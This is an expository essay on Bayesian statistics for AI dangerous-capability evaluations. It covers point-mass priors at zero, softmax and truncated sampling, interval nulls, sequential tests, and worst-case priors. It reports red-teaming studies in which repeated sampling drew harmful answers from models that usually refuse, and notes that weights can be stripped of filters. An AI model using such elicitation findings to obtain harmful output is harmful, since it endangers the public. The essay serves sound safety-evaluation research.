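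Before that success, averaging the two parts into a single estimate of θ would have hidden the small chance that the model can do the task, which anyone deciding whether to release it needs to know about. A 1% chance that the capability is present, times an average rate of 1% if it is, gives about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,400. This is the right probability for the next attempt, but it describes the model badly, because the posterior gives hardly any probability to rates near 1 in 10,400. A model that really had that rate would have a 62% chance of at least one success in 10,000 further attempts, while under the mixture that chance is about 1%. The expected number of successes is about one in both cases, but under the mixture it comes from the 1% chance that the model can do the task, in which case it would succeed about a hundred times on average.

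Rouder and colleagues see a benefit in averaging. It pulls small observed effects strongly towards zero and barely changes large ones, which keeps researchers from overstating modest findings. In a safety test, the same pull makes the model look less capable, so it guards against overstating the capability, which is the less harmful mistake. Jeffreys doubted that anyone would use the averaged distribution and expected people to adopt the more probable hypothesis for convenience. An evaluator who did that here would report that the capability is absent and ignore the remaining 1% probability that it is present.

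### When a 95% interval does not exist

A credible interval is a range that contains θ with a stated posterior probability, often 95%. Under a continuous prior, the probability that θ lies at or below a bound rises smoothly as the bound increases, so some bound always gives exactly 95%. With a point mass, this probability jumps at zero, so no bound gives a probability inside the jump.

With π₀ = 0.5 and 30 failures, the jump runs from 0 to 96.9%. No range has a probability of exactly 95%, because any range that includes zero has at least 96.9% and any range that excludes it has at most 3.1%. There is a 99% upper bound, at θ = 3.6%. With π₀ = 0.1, the jump is only to 77.5%, and the 95% upper bound is 4.7%, about half of what the uniform prior alone would give. The first case is dangerous because a program that looks for the lowest bound with at least 95% probability will return zero, and a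 reader may think that thirty attempts have ruled out even very small rates.

Campbell and Gustafson call the missing levels the "incredibility interval". Their examples concern effects that can be positive or negative. In one, 100 observations with a known standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.205, and the prior puts half its probability on zero and the rest on a normal curve around it. The usual one-sided 95% confidence interval, which involves no prior, starts at 0.04 and so excludes zero. A one-sided credible interval that just includes zero has a probability of 99.1%, and one that just excludes it has a probability of 43.6%. Getting exactly 95% requires choosing the end point at random, so that the interval sometimes includes zero and sometimes just excludes it. Campbell and Gustafson describe this procedure to illustrate the problem and do not recommend it.

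They also warn against using the point mass to test for an effect and then reporting an interval from the continuous part alone. That interval assumes the effect exists, so it needs to be reported with the probability that the effect is absent. For a decision about release, it may be simpler to calculate the probability that θ exceeds a stated threshold, since that probability always exists. After thirty failures, the probability that θ is above 1% is 2.3% with π₀ = 0.5 and 56% with π₀ = 0.01.

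## Can a language model's success rate ever be exactly zero?

A point mass at zero makes sense only if the success rate θ could be zero, or so close to it that the difference doesn't matter. For language models, there is a short argument that θ is always positive.

### The argument from softmax

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

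p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a positive probability, however low its score. An answer's probability is the product of finitely many token probabilities, so it is also positive. If at least one string of tokens would count as a success, the model has some chance of producing it, so θ is above zero.

Training also discourages probabilities of zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the training penalty for a word that occurs in the text grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. Models therefore give every word a little probability, including words that make no sense in context.

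The resulting success rate can be extremely small. Suppose only one exploit works, it is 1,000 tokens long, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Picking tokens at random would produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. A model that gave each correct token a 1% probability would produce it with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If eight billion people had each made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang, the total would be less than 10³⁷.

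The argument that θ is positive applies equally to a random typist and to a model with random, untrained weights, so a positive θ does not distinguish a capable model from a useless one. The argument also does not strictly hold on a real computer, because rounding can make a token's probability exactly zero. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this happens to any token that scores more than about 104 below the best one.

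### Rates too small to see by sampling

Small models have positive rates far below anything that ordinary testing would detect. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculated lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They found some harmful answers and added up the model's probabilities of giving them. This sum cannot exceed the total probability of a harmful answer. In all 40 combinations of prompt and sampling settings, which covered four prompts, ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no harmful answers. The lower bound was still positive in 38 of them, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. In the other two it was zero, which means only that the search found no harmful answers. In one setting for Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, while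 the 95% upper limit from sampling was 26%.

Larger samples reveal some of the less extreme rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Some of the answers counted as harmful may not have been, because another model judged them, and a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of the requests.

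Both experiments measure failures to refuse, not ability. Three of Nazeri and colleagues' four experiments counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words. A model that can produce an answer but usually refuses will probably give it far more often than a model without the capability would produce it by chance. The experiments show that a model can score zero on a test even when its true rate is small but positive, but they don't show how small that rate is when the model lacks the capability.

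### "The null hypothesis is always false"

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen and the statistician John Tukey made a broader version of this argument decades ago. They held that a null hypothesis of no difference is practically never exactly true, because any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost anything we can measure. Researchers will therefore always find a difference if their sample is large enough. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 characteristics of about 57,000 Minnesota school students and found a statistically significant relationship in all 105 pairs.

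This argument applies most directly to uplift. Access to a model is bound to change what people do in some way, so its average effect on their success is unlikely to be exactly zero. The argument is less convincing for a success rate, because a rate can't go below zero and some systems clearly have a rate of exactly zero. A pocket calculator, for example, has a zero success rate at sending emails, whatever keys someone presses.

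Berger and Delampady (1987) say in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* that an exact null is "rare, and perhaps impossible". Vitamin C, they say, surely has some effect on the common cold, though perhaps a minuscule one. Even the claim that a person has no extrasensory perception rarely fits an exact null in practice, because small biases in the experiment shift the expected result. They still accept a point mass as an approximation to a claim people can sensibly believe, that the effect is negligible, and π₀ is then the prior probability of that claim. They add that the Bayes factor does not depend on π₀, so it can measure the evidence even for someone who doubts the chosen π₀.

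The objection therefore rules out a literal reading of the point mass at zero, but the point mass may still work as an approximation. For a language model, the literal reading is also sometimes correct, because the success rate can be exactly zero.

### Zeros that are built in

The softmax argument holds only if the model samples from all its tokens, some string of tokens would succeed, and nothing else prevents success. When any of these conditions is false, θ can be exactly zero.

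*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose architecture and training data are enough to conclude, without any tests, that it cannot process audio. This zero comes from the model itself, as do the zeros of models that use something other than softmax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes entmax, a family of functions that can give some words a probability of exactly zero, and the model learns these zeros in training. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sparsemax, a member of the same family, as a sampling method that also sets the probability of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero.

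Many zeros come from the sampling method. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". With p set to 0.95, top-p sampling removes every other word, so the model can never open a document with "Donald Duck".

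The model could still write about the duck by starting differently. Truncation makes a task impossible only if every successful answer includes a token that truncation excludes, which is hard to establish for a task with many solutions. Nazeri and colleagues kept only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step in all their experiments and still found positive probabilities in nearly every case.

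The extreme form of truncation is greedy decoding, which always takes the single most likely token. Apart from small rounding differences between runs, the same prompt then always produces the same answer. If nothing else in the task is random, θ for that prompt is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. A zero under greedy decoding can become nonzero under ordinary sampling. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer to over 98% of the requests under greedy decoding, but ordinary sampling from the same weights eventually produced one for most of them.

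| What makes θ zero | Where the zero belongs | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No way to take in audio | Model | A separate program that transcribes the audio |
| Sparse probabilities learned in training | Model | Retraining, or a different output function |
| No network connection | Deployment | Connecting a tool |
| Answer too long for the output limit | Deployment, up to the most text the model can handle | A higher limit, or splitting the task |
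| Top-k, top-p or greedy decoding | Deployment | A change of setting |
| Filter that blocks a fixed list of strings | Deployment | Removing the filter, or an answer that the list does not match |

A success rate of zero that results from how a model is deployed is little evidence of what its weights can do. Anyone who obtains the weights can change the sampling settings, remove the filter and add tools. Even when the zero results from the model itself, new equipment may raise the rate, as in the example of the transcription program. *Safety Cases* (2024) warns that improvements made after release, such as better scaffolding, can invalidate an argument that a model is unable to do harm, and says developers must therefore show a large margin of safety.

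### When a point can stand in for "below ε"

For most capabilities, nothing built into the model makes its success rate θ exactly zero, so the claim worth testing is that θ lies below some small threshold ε. Berger and Delampady worked out when an exact point is a good substitute for such an interval. For the average of n measurements with a known standard deviation σ, the substitution is reasonable if the interval is no wider than half the standard error, σ/√n, and the continuous part of the prior puts little probability inside the interval. In their examples, this keeps the error in the Bayes factor to roughly 10%.

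With σ = 1, the interval can be up to 0.05 wide for 100 measurements but only 0.005 wide for 10,000, because a larger sample can distinguish smaller effects from zero. An interval of fixed width therefore fails the condition once the sample is large enough.

A similar condition for zero results follows from the formulas for the mixture prior. If θ lies somewhere between 0 and ε, the probability of n straight failures is between (1 − ε)^n and 1. If θ is instead spread evenly from ε to 1, the average probability of n failures is (1 − ε)^n/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second shows that the Bayes factor in favour of "θ is below ε" lies between

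n + 1 and (n + 1)/(1 − ε)^n.

A point mass at exactly zero gives a Bayes factor of n + 1. Since (1 − ε)^n is at least 1 − nε, the two Bayes factors differ by a fraction of at most about nε when nε is far below 1, so the point mass is a good approximation in that case.

If ε is 0.01% and the model fails 100 times, nε is 0.01 and the Bayes factor is between 101 and 102, however the prior probability is spread within the interval. If ε is 1% and the model fails 1,000 times, nε is 10 and the Bayes factor could be anything from 1,001 to about 23 million. The point mass gives the lowest of these values, so it is a cautious choice here, understating the support for a rate below 1%.

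### The condition has to hold in use as well

Replacing a success rate of ε with zero is safe for a forecast only if ε times the number of future attempts is also far below 1, because a model with that rate will eventually succeed given enough attempts. The table shows a model with a success rate of one in a million.

| Attempts at θ = 10⁻⁶ | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
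| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically certain |

A test of 100 attempts cannot distinguish this model, which succeeds about once in a million attempts, from one that never succeeds. Over 100 million attempts, it would succeed about 100 times. Angell and colleagues use the same rate to show that a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful output a day. Their approximation implies that at least one is certain every day, but the daily chance is about 63%.

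The number that matters is how many people try the dangerous task, which is much smaller than the total number of queries. It can still be far larger than the number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Different prompts also have different success rates. If the i-th attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is

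1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and much of it often comes from the few prompts with the highest rates.

Researchers have other ways to estimate small rates besides counting successes. Jones and colleagues mostly read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output, so they can measure rates too small to produce a success in the test. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, which lets them estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Both methods need some harmful outputs to work with, so they are less useful when nobody knows what a successful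 answer looks like.

### Replacing the spike with a chimney

Spreading the point mass over a narrow range of rates next to zero gives what statisticians call a "hill-and-chimney" prior. The chimney is the part over that narrow range, and the hill is the low, broad continuous part outside it. With half the probability on rates below 0.01%, as in the earlier example, the chimney is about 5,000 high and the hill about 0.5. As the chimney narrows, it gets taller, and in the limit it becomes the spike.

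The whole prior is now one ordinary density, so a 95% credible interval always exists. However, the density has an artificial drop at 0.01%, and a rate just below that point gets about 10,000 times the density of a rate just above it. A smooth, steep peak avoids the sudden drop, but the analyst still has to choose its width.

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the chimney. Suppose θ is inside a chimney that ends at ε = 10⁻⁶. If the prior is spread evenly over the chimney, the probability that the next 100 million attempts all fail is 1%. If it is spread evenly over powers of ten from 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶ (roughly the range of Nazeri and colleagues' bounds), that probability is 92%. With a spike, it is 100%. A hundred failures give no reason to prefer one shape over another, so an evaluator has to justify the choice using knowledge of how the model could succeed.

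### Testing the threshold directly

Testing an interval null doesn't require a prior with a spike at zero or a chimney near it. After 100 failures, the uniform prior gives a 64% probability that θ is below 1%. The mixture prior with π₀ = 0.5 gave a 99.0% probability that θ is exactly zero. This looks like a contradiction, because the much stronger claim has the higher probability.

The difference comes from the starting odds. Under the uniform prior, the odds that θ is below 1% start at 1 to 99. A hundred failures multiply them by about 174, which gives 174 to 99, or a probability of 64%. A hill-and-chimney prior that spreads half its probability evenly below 1% and the other half evenly above starts at 1 to 1, so the same hundred failures raise the probability to 99.4%. Researchers who choose an interval null therefore avoid the claim that θ is exactly zero, but they must still say how probable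 a small rate was beforehand.

A classical significance test doesn't need a prior, but it also doesn't give a probability that the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi take this approach in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* The evaluator fixes a safety threshold p₀ and assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀. If so few successes would be very improbable under that assumption, the evaluator rejects it and concludes that the rate is below p₀. With p₀ = 1% and a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly clearing a model, 299 attempts without a success are enough.

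Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which show how often a test clears a model whose true success rate is below the 1% threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% records no successes in 299 attempts only 74% of the time. Allowing one success in 473 attempts raises this to 92% and keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% rate at 5%.

Their sequential test can reduce the number of attempts by using the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once it crosses an upper or lower threshold. In the example above, the ratio compares rates of 0.1% and 1%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10, which cancels about 254 failures. If the evaluator accepts a 10% risk of failing to clear a model whose rate is 0.1%, the ratio has to reach 18, which takes 320 straight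 failures.

That is 32% fewer attempts than the fixed plan of 473. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. But the sequential test saves nothing compared with a plan of 299 attempts that stops at the first success, because it requires a slightly longer run of failures.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a model's success rate is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, ten independent tests, each with a 5% error risk, have a 40% chance of wrongly placing at least one rate below the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the required run of failures from 299 to 528 for each capability. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little statistical power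 for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

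## How should the probability above zero be spread?

After 100 failures, the mixture prior with π₀ = 0.5 gave a 99.0% probability that a model's success rate θ is exactly zero. That result assumes that the continuous part of the prior is uniform, which makes a success rate near 90% as likely, before testing, as one near 1%.

The Beta(a, 1) family shows how much the choice of prior matters. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1), so a = 1 is the uniform prior, and smaller values of a put more probability near zero. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of θ = 0, followed by the posterior probability of θ = 0 if π₀ = 0.5.

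| Failures, no successes | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 (91.7%) | 3.7 (78.7%) | 1.33 (57.1%) |
| 100 | 101 (99.0%) | 11.3 (91.9%) | 1.67 (62.5%) |
| 1,000 | 1,001 (99.9%) | 35.7 (97.3%) | 2.10 (67.7%) |
| 1 million | 1,000,001 (over 99.99%) | 1,128 (99.9%) | 4.18 (80.7%) |

Reaching 95%, which took 18 failures under the uniform prior, takes 283 with a = 0.5 and about 3.7 trillion with a = 0.1.

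Each shape represents a belief about how often a model succeeds if it can do the task at all. Under the uniform prior, the median success rate for such a model is 50%, so 100 straight failures would be very unlikely. The median drops to 25% with a = 0.5 and to about one in a thousand with a = 0.1. A model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts would usually fail 100 times in a row. An evaluator who picks the uniform prior because it looks neutral is therefore assuming that a capable model probably succeeds often.

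### Why the evidence grows like n^a

After k − 1 failures, a Beta(a, 1) prior has become Beta(a, k), which gives the next attempt a probability of k/(k + a) of failing. The probability M of n straight failures is the product of these terms for k = 1 to n. The Bayes factor for zero is therefore

1/M = (1 + a)(1 + a/2)(1 + a/3) … (1 + a/n).

When k is large, the logarithm of each bracket is close to a/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows like a × ln n, and the Bayes factor grows like n^a. More exactly, it approaches n^a/Γ(1 + a), where Γ is the gamma function. For a between 0 and 1, dividing by Γ(1 + a) raises the result by at most 13%.

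A run of n failures nearly rules out rates well above 1/n but is almost no evidence against rates well below it. The Bayes factor therefore depends mostly on how much of the continuous part lies at rates too low for the tests to detect. It is roughly 1 divided by the prior probability, within the continuous part, that θ is below 1/n. Under Beta(a, 1), that probability is n^(−a).

### Vaguer alternatives favour the null

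Statisticians have known since the 1930s that a point null gains support when its rival is spread thinly. The standard example has n measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the null hypothesis is that their true mean is zero. If the mean is not zero, the prior for it is a normal curve around zero with standard deviation τ. Let z be the distance of the observed average from zero, in standard errors. The Bayes factor for the null is then

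√(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)).

*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two problems that other writers often confuse. In Bartlett's paradox, the data stay fixed while τ increases. The exponential term levels off but the square root keeps growing, so the Bayes factor eventually favours the null whatever the data were. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on large effects that the data contradict, so on average it predicts the data badly. In Lindley's paradox, z stays fixed while n increases. A classical test keeps rejecting the null at the same significance level, but the Bayes factor comes to favour it. Harold Jeffreys described the conflict in 1935, before Lindley and Bartlett wrote about it in 1957.

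The choice of τ can change which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours, even without a large sample. In *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, Lovric (2025) considers 50 measurements with z = 2 and gets a Bayes factor of 0.83 with τ = 0.8, slightly against the null, and 1.47 with τ = 1.5, slightly in its favour. With 5,000 measurements and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor rises from 0.62 to 20.7 as τ goes from 0.05 to 2. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors for point nulls may be less suitable as default measures of evidence than their supporters claim.

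Ormerod and colleagues think the paradox is less serious. They argue that Lindley's version will rarely happen in large samples, because z grows with the sample when the null is false. For Bartlett's version, they propose "cake priors", which become vague at different speeds under the two hypotheses so that the troublesome terms cancel. They work these out for means and linear models, but not for a rate at the edge of its range.

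Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the use of an exact null. His example is an experiment on whether people can influence random event generators by thought, in which about 50.018% of 104,490,000 trials were successes. A classical test rejects pure chance with a p-value of about 0.0003, while a standard Bayesian test favours pure chance by about 19 to 1. Wijayatunga argues that if any rate from 49.95% to 50.05% is as good as 50%, the data support the null. This is sensible, but the Bayes factor for "θ is below ε" still depends on how the evaluator spreads prior probability over the rates above ε.

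In Lovric's examples, changing the continuous part of the prior reversed the direction of the evidence. This cannot happen when the data are a run of failures, because no positive success rate makes failures more probable than θ = 0 does, so the Bayes factor for zero is never below 1. The continuous part can still change the overall conclusion. With π₀ = 0.1 and 100 failures, the posterior probability of θ = 0 is 91.8% if a = 1, 55.7% if a = 0.5 and 15.6% if a = 0.1.

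Second, the meaning of "vague" depends on the scale. Suppose an evaluator is unsure of the order of magnitude of θ and spreads the continuous part of the prior evenly over powers of ten. If the range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 1, 100 failures give a Bayes factor of 1.60 in favour of zero. If it runs from 10⁻³⁴ to 1, the Bayes factor is 1.07. The vaguer prior favours the null less here because the added range contains only rates too small for the tests to detect.

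### Haldane and Kaur on the same evidence

Under Haldane's formula, the probability that the success rate is exactly zero rises towards 1 as failures accumulate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, seems to contradict this. Kaur compares a model that is capable of a harmful output with one that is incapable of it under any elicitation procedure. Kaur writes that a clean set of n tests has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two models "whatever n is", because a capable model that rarely produces the output would probably have passed too.

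The n^a rule shows that Haldane's formula and Kaur's result can both be right. For any fixed a above zero, the Bayes factor grows without limit as n increases, as Haldane's formula requires. With n fixed, the factor shrinks towards 1 as a approaches zero, which is Kaur's result. With a = 0.01, the factor is 1.05 after 100 failures and only 1.15 after a million, so no evaluator could run enough tests to make it large.

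Taken literally, though, "whatever n is" is too strong for a model with a positive success rate in the tests. 500 failures favour a rate of zero over a rate of one in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.005, but a million failures favour it by a factor of about 22,000. For such a model, Kaur's claim holds only while n times the rate is far below 1. The claim is literally true if a capable model would succeed only under a procedure that nobody tried. Its success rate in the tested set-up can then be zero, and more failures in that set-up are no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

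The practical disagreement is therefore about where the success rates of capable models tend to lie, and there are some data on that.

### What repeated sampling shows about small rates

When researchers let a model try each of many tasks k times, they often plot the share of tasks still unsolved. The chance of failing any one task k times in a row shrinks exponentially with k, but the average of this chance over tasks often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k.

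Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used data from the Pythia family of small language models on 128 mathematics problems, and from attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 to answer 159 harmful requests. Some tasks in each set had extremely low success rates, and these dominated the average once the model had solved the easier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average falls like k^(−b) if and only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1).

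This exponent b is the a of the Beta(a, 1) prior. The expected share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is the same integral as M, the average probability of k failures, with the distribution of success rates across tasks replacing the continuous part of the prior. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also models problems' success rates as draws from a beta distribution. A study of repeated sampling can therefore estimate the Bayes factor that an evaluator needs, if its tasks resemble the dangerous one. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that exponents below 1 are more common, citing an earlier analysis by Noam Levi. That counts against the uniform prior, whose exponent is 1.

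The Bayes factor depends on the largest possible success rate as well as the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter to fit their data because most of their distributions stopped at a maximum success rate, such as 10% or 1%. If the continuous part of the prior is uniform but stops at 10%, 100 failures give a Bayes factor of about 10 in favor of zero, compared with 101 if it covers the full range. If it stops at 1%, the factor is 1.6, about as weak as for Beta(0.1, 1).

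Neither of these can be worked out from the average success rate. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy on arithmetic tests could solve very different shares of the problems after repeated attempts. The effect on the Bayes factor can be very large. If every capable model succeeded exactly 10% of the time, 100 failures would favour zero by about 38,000 to 1. Under a Beta(1/9, 1) prior, which also has an average of 10%, the same failures would favour zero by only 1.8 to 1.

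In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on two small models. They collected five answers to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers at almost the same average rate in both runs, but 16.0% of the prompts with no unsafe answer in the first run had at least one in the second. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 3.8%.

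Three possible distributions of the rate per prompt predict quite different results for Qwen:

| | Average unsafe rate | Prompts with an unsafe answer in 5 | In 150 | In 150, if none in the first 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7.5% | 14% | 27% | 16% |
| Uniform | 50% | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.61) | 7.6% | 14% | 27% | 16% |
| Half exactly zero, half Beta(0.13, 0.73) | 7.6% | 15% | 27% | 15% |

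Beta(0.05, 0.61) fits well, whereas the uniform distribution fits poorly. Using this beta distribution as the continuous part of the prior would give a Bayes factor of only 1.35 in favor of a probability of exactly zero after 100 failures.

This is a reason to expect many small rates, but it can't be used directly as a prior for a dangerous capability. The AIRBench data and the harmful requests in Schaeffer and colleagues' study measure failures to refuse, not ability. The Pythia models are small and old. An automated judge labelled the AIRBench answers and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200, so some of the unsafe answers that turned up late may be mislabelled.

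Not every model shows the pattern. The attackers got Llama 3 8B to answer every harmful request within their sampling budget, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that its success rates did not pile up near zero. Training may also change the exponent. In a simplified linear model that can be solved exactly, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows that very small success rates become less common as training reduces the model's error, until a component that does not depend on training dominates. An exponent measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

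### Unsolvable tasks and very rarely solved ones

The last row of the AIRBench table assumes that half of the prompts can never produce an unsafe answer, while the row above it assumes that every prompt can. Both fit the data about equally well, and repeated sampling cannot distinguish between such assumptions if the rates of unsafe answers are small enough.

Suppose researchers have a model attempt each of 128 tasks 10,000 times. If the model's success rate on 20 of those tasks is one in a billion rather than zero, the chance that this changes the study's results is at most 20 × 10,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.02%. Enough additional attempts would reveal a rate of one in a billion, but a still smaller rate would then be just as hard to distinguish from zero.

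Schaeffer and colleagues face the same limit. With n samples per task, they cannot tell apart success rates between 0 and 1/n, so they count the tasks in that range and choose a smooth curve with the right total probability there. The data determine the total, but the curve's shape within the range is an assumption. Putting some of that probability on exactly zero would match the count just as well.

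Evaluators can use such studies to choose the continuous part of the prior over rates that the sampling could detect, but the studies do not give a value for π₀. If evaluators assign every unsolved task a small positive rate and also put a point mass at zero, they may count the impossible tasks twice and understate the evidence from failures.

### The worst continuous part is a single point

Software engineers who certify safety-critical systems have the same difficulty. They may have good reasons to think that a program has no dangerous faults, but little idea how often it would fail if it had one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, propose stating only the probability that the program is free of faults and using whatever continuous part of the prior gives the most pessimistic forecast. A dangerous failure corresponds to a model's success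 in a capability test, and the probability of no faults corresponds to π₀.

Suppose the model has failed n times and the evaluator wants the probability R that the next m attempts fail too. Bayes' rule gives

R = (π₀ + (1 − π₀)Mₙ₊ₘ) / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)Mₙ),

where Mₙ is the average of (1 − θ)^n over the continuous part. By Hölder's inequality, Mₙ₊ₘ can never be smaller than Mₙ raised to the power (n + m)/n, and it equals that value only if the continuous part sits on one success rate. Any spread-out continuous part can therefore be replaced by a single point that has the same Mₙ and gives a forecast at least as bad.

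The remaining step is to find the worst point. Take π₀ = 0.5 and as many future attempts as past ones, and write x for the probability that a model at this point fails n times in a row. Then Mₙ = x and Mₙ₊ₘ = x², so

R = (1 + x²)/(1 + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. At that value, R = 2x = 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. A model that has failed n times therefore has at least about an 83% chance of failing the next n, however the evaluator spreads the probability above zero. With 100 past failures, that chance is lowest when all the probability above zero is on a success rate of about 0.88%. A model with that rate is quite likely to succeed at least once in the next 100 attempts, and the rate is still plausible after 100 failures.

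For any π₀, the same steps give a lower limit of 2√π₀/(1 + √π₀). The limit is 97% for π₀ = 0.9, 48% for π₀ = 0.1 and 18% for π₀ = 0.01. The next table compares the worst case with the Beta(a, 1) priors, all with π₀ = 0.5 and 100 past failures.

| Continuous part | Next 100 attempts all fail | Next 1,000 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = 1 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| a = 0.5 | 97.6% | 94.3% |
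| a = 0.1 | 97.5% | 92.0% |
| Worst single point | 82.8% | 59.6% |

Strigini and Povyakalo warn specifically about the uniform prior, calling its conservatism "deceptive". It seems pessimistic because it expects a faulty program to fail half the time, but a prior that predicts frequent failures loses weight quickly when none occur. With π₀ = 0.5, an evaluator who uses the uniform prior starts with a 25% chance that the next attempt succeeds, while one who uses Beta(0.1, 1) starts at 4.5%. After 100 failed attempts, the first evaluator's chance is the lower of the two, at about 1 in 10,400 compared with about 1 in 2,700.

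They also warn that the worst-case prior is the worst only for the forecast it was built for. The point that minimises the chance of 100 further failures leaves θ = 0 with a probability of 71%, which is higher than the 62.5% under Beta(0.1, 1). The worst prior for the claim that θ is exactly zero puts its point so close to zero that the failures leave the probability at π₀, as in Kaur's comparison. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, say more generally that conservatism of this kind is "relative, not absolute".

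Nobody believes that every capable model has the same success rate, and Strigini and Povyakalo admit that so much pessimism can make a forecast useless. Salako and Muhammad extend the method to an evaluator who can say how probable several ranges of θ are. The worst prior then has one point for each range. If the evaluator can justify putting half of the continuous part on rates above 10%, the 83% limit rises to 90%. The AIRBench data suggest that this may be hard to justify.

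The guarantee also weakens as the ratio of future attempts to tests grows. For π₀ = 0.5, the limit is 97% when there are ten times as many tests as future attempts and 60% when there are ten times as many future attempts as tests. Beyond that, it keeps falling towards π₀. After release, a model usually gets far more attempts than it had in testing, so its worst-case forecast is barely higher than the π₀ the evaluator chose at the start.

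## How much prior probability should go on zero?

The worst-case forecast for a widely used model depends almost entirely on π₀, and more testing may not help much. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, consider an assessor who gives a program a 50% chance of never failing and a 5% chance of failing more than once in 1,000 uses. The assessor has no view on how the other 45% is spread over the smaller failure rates. In the worst case, 100,000 uses without a failure raise the probability that the program never fails from 50% to only 52.6%. An evaluator therefore has to justify π₀ with something other than the test results.

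### Jeffreys's one half

Harold Jeffreys put half the prior probability on the null hypothesis to express ignorance about whether there is an effect. This is also convenient, because when the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. Readers who disagree with that prior can multiply the Bayes factor by their own prior odds.

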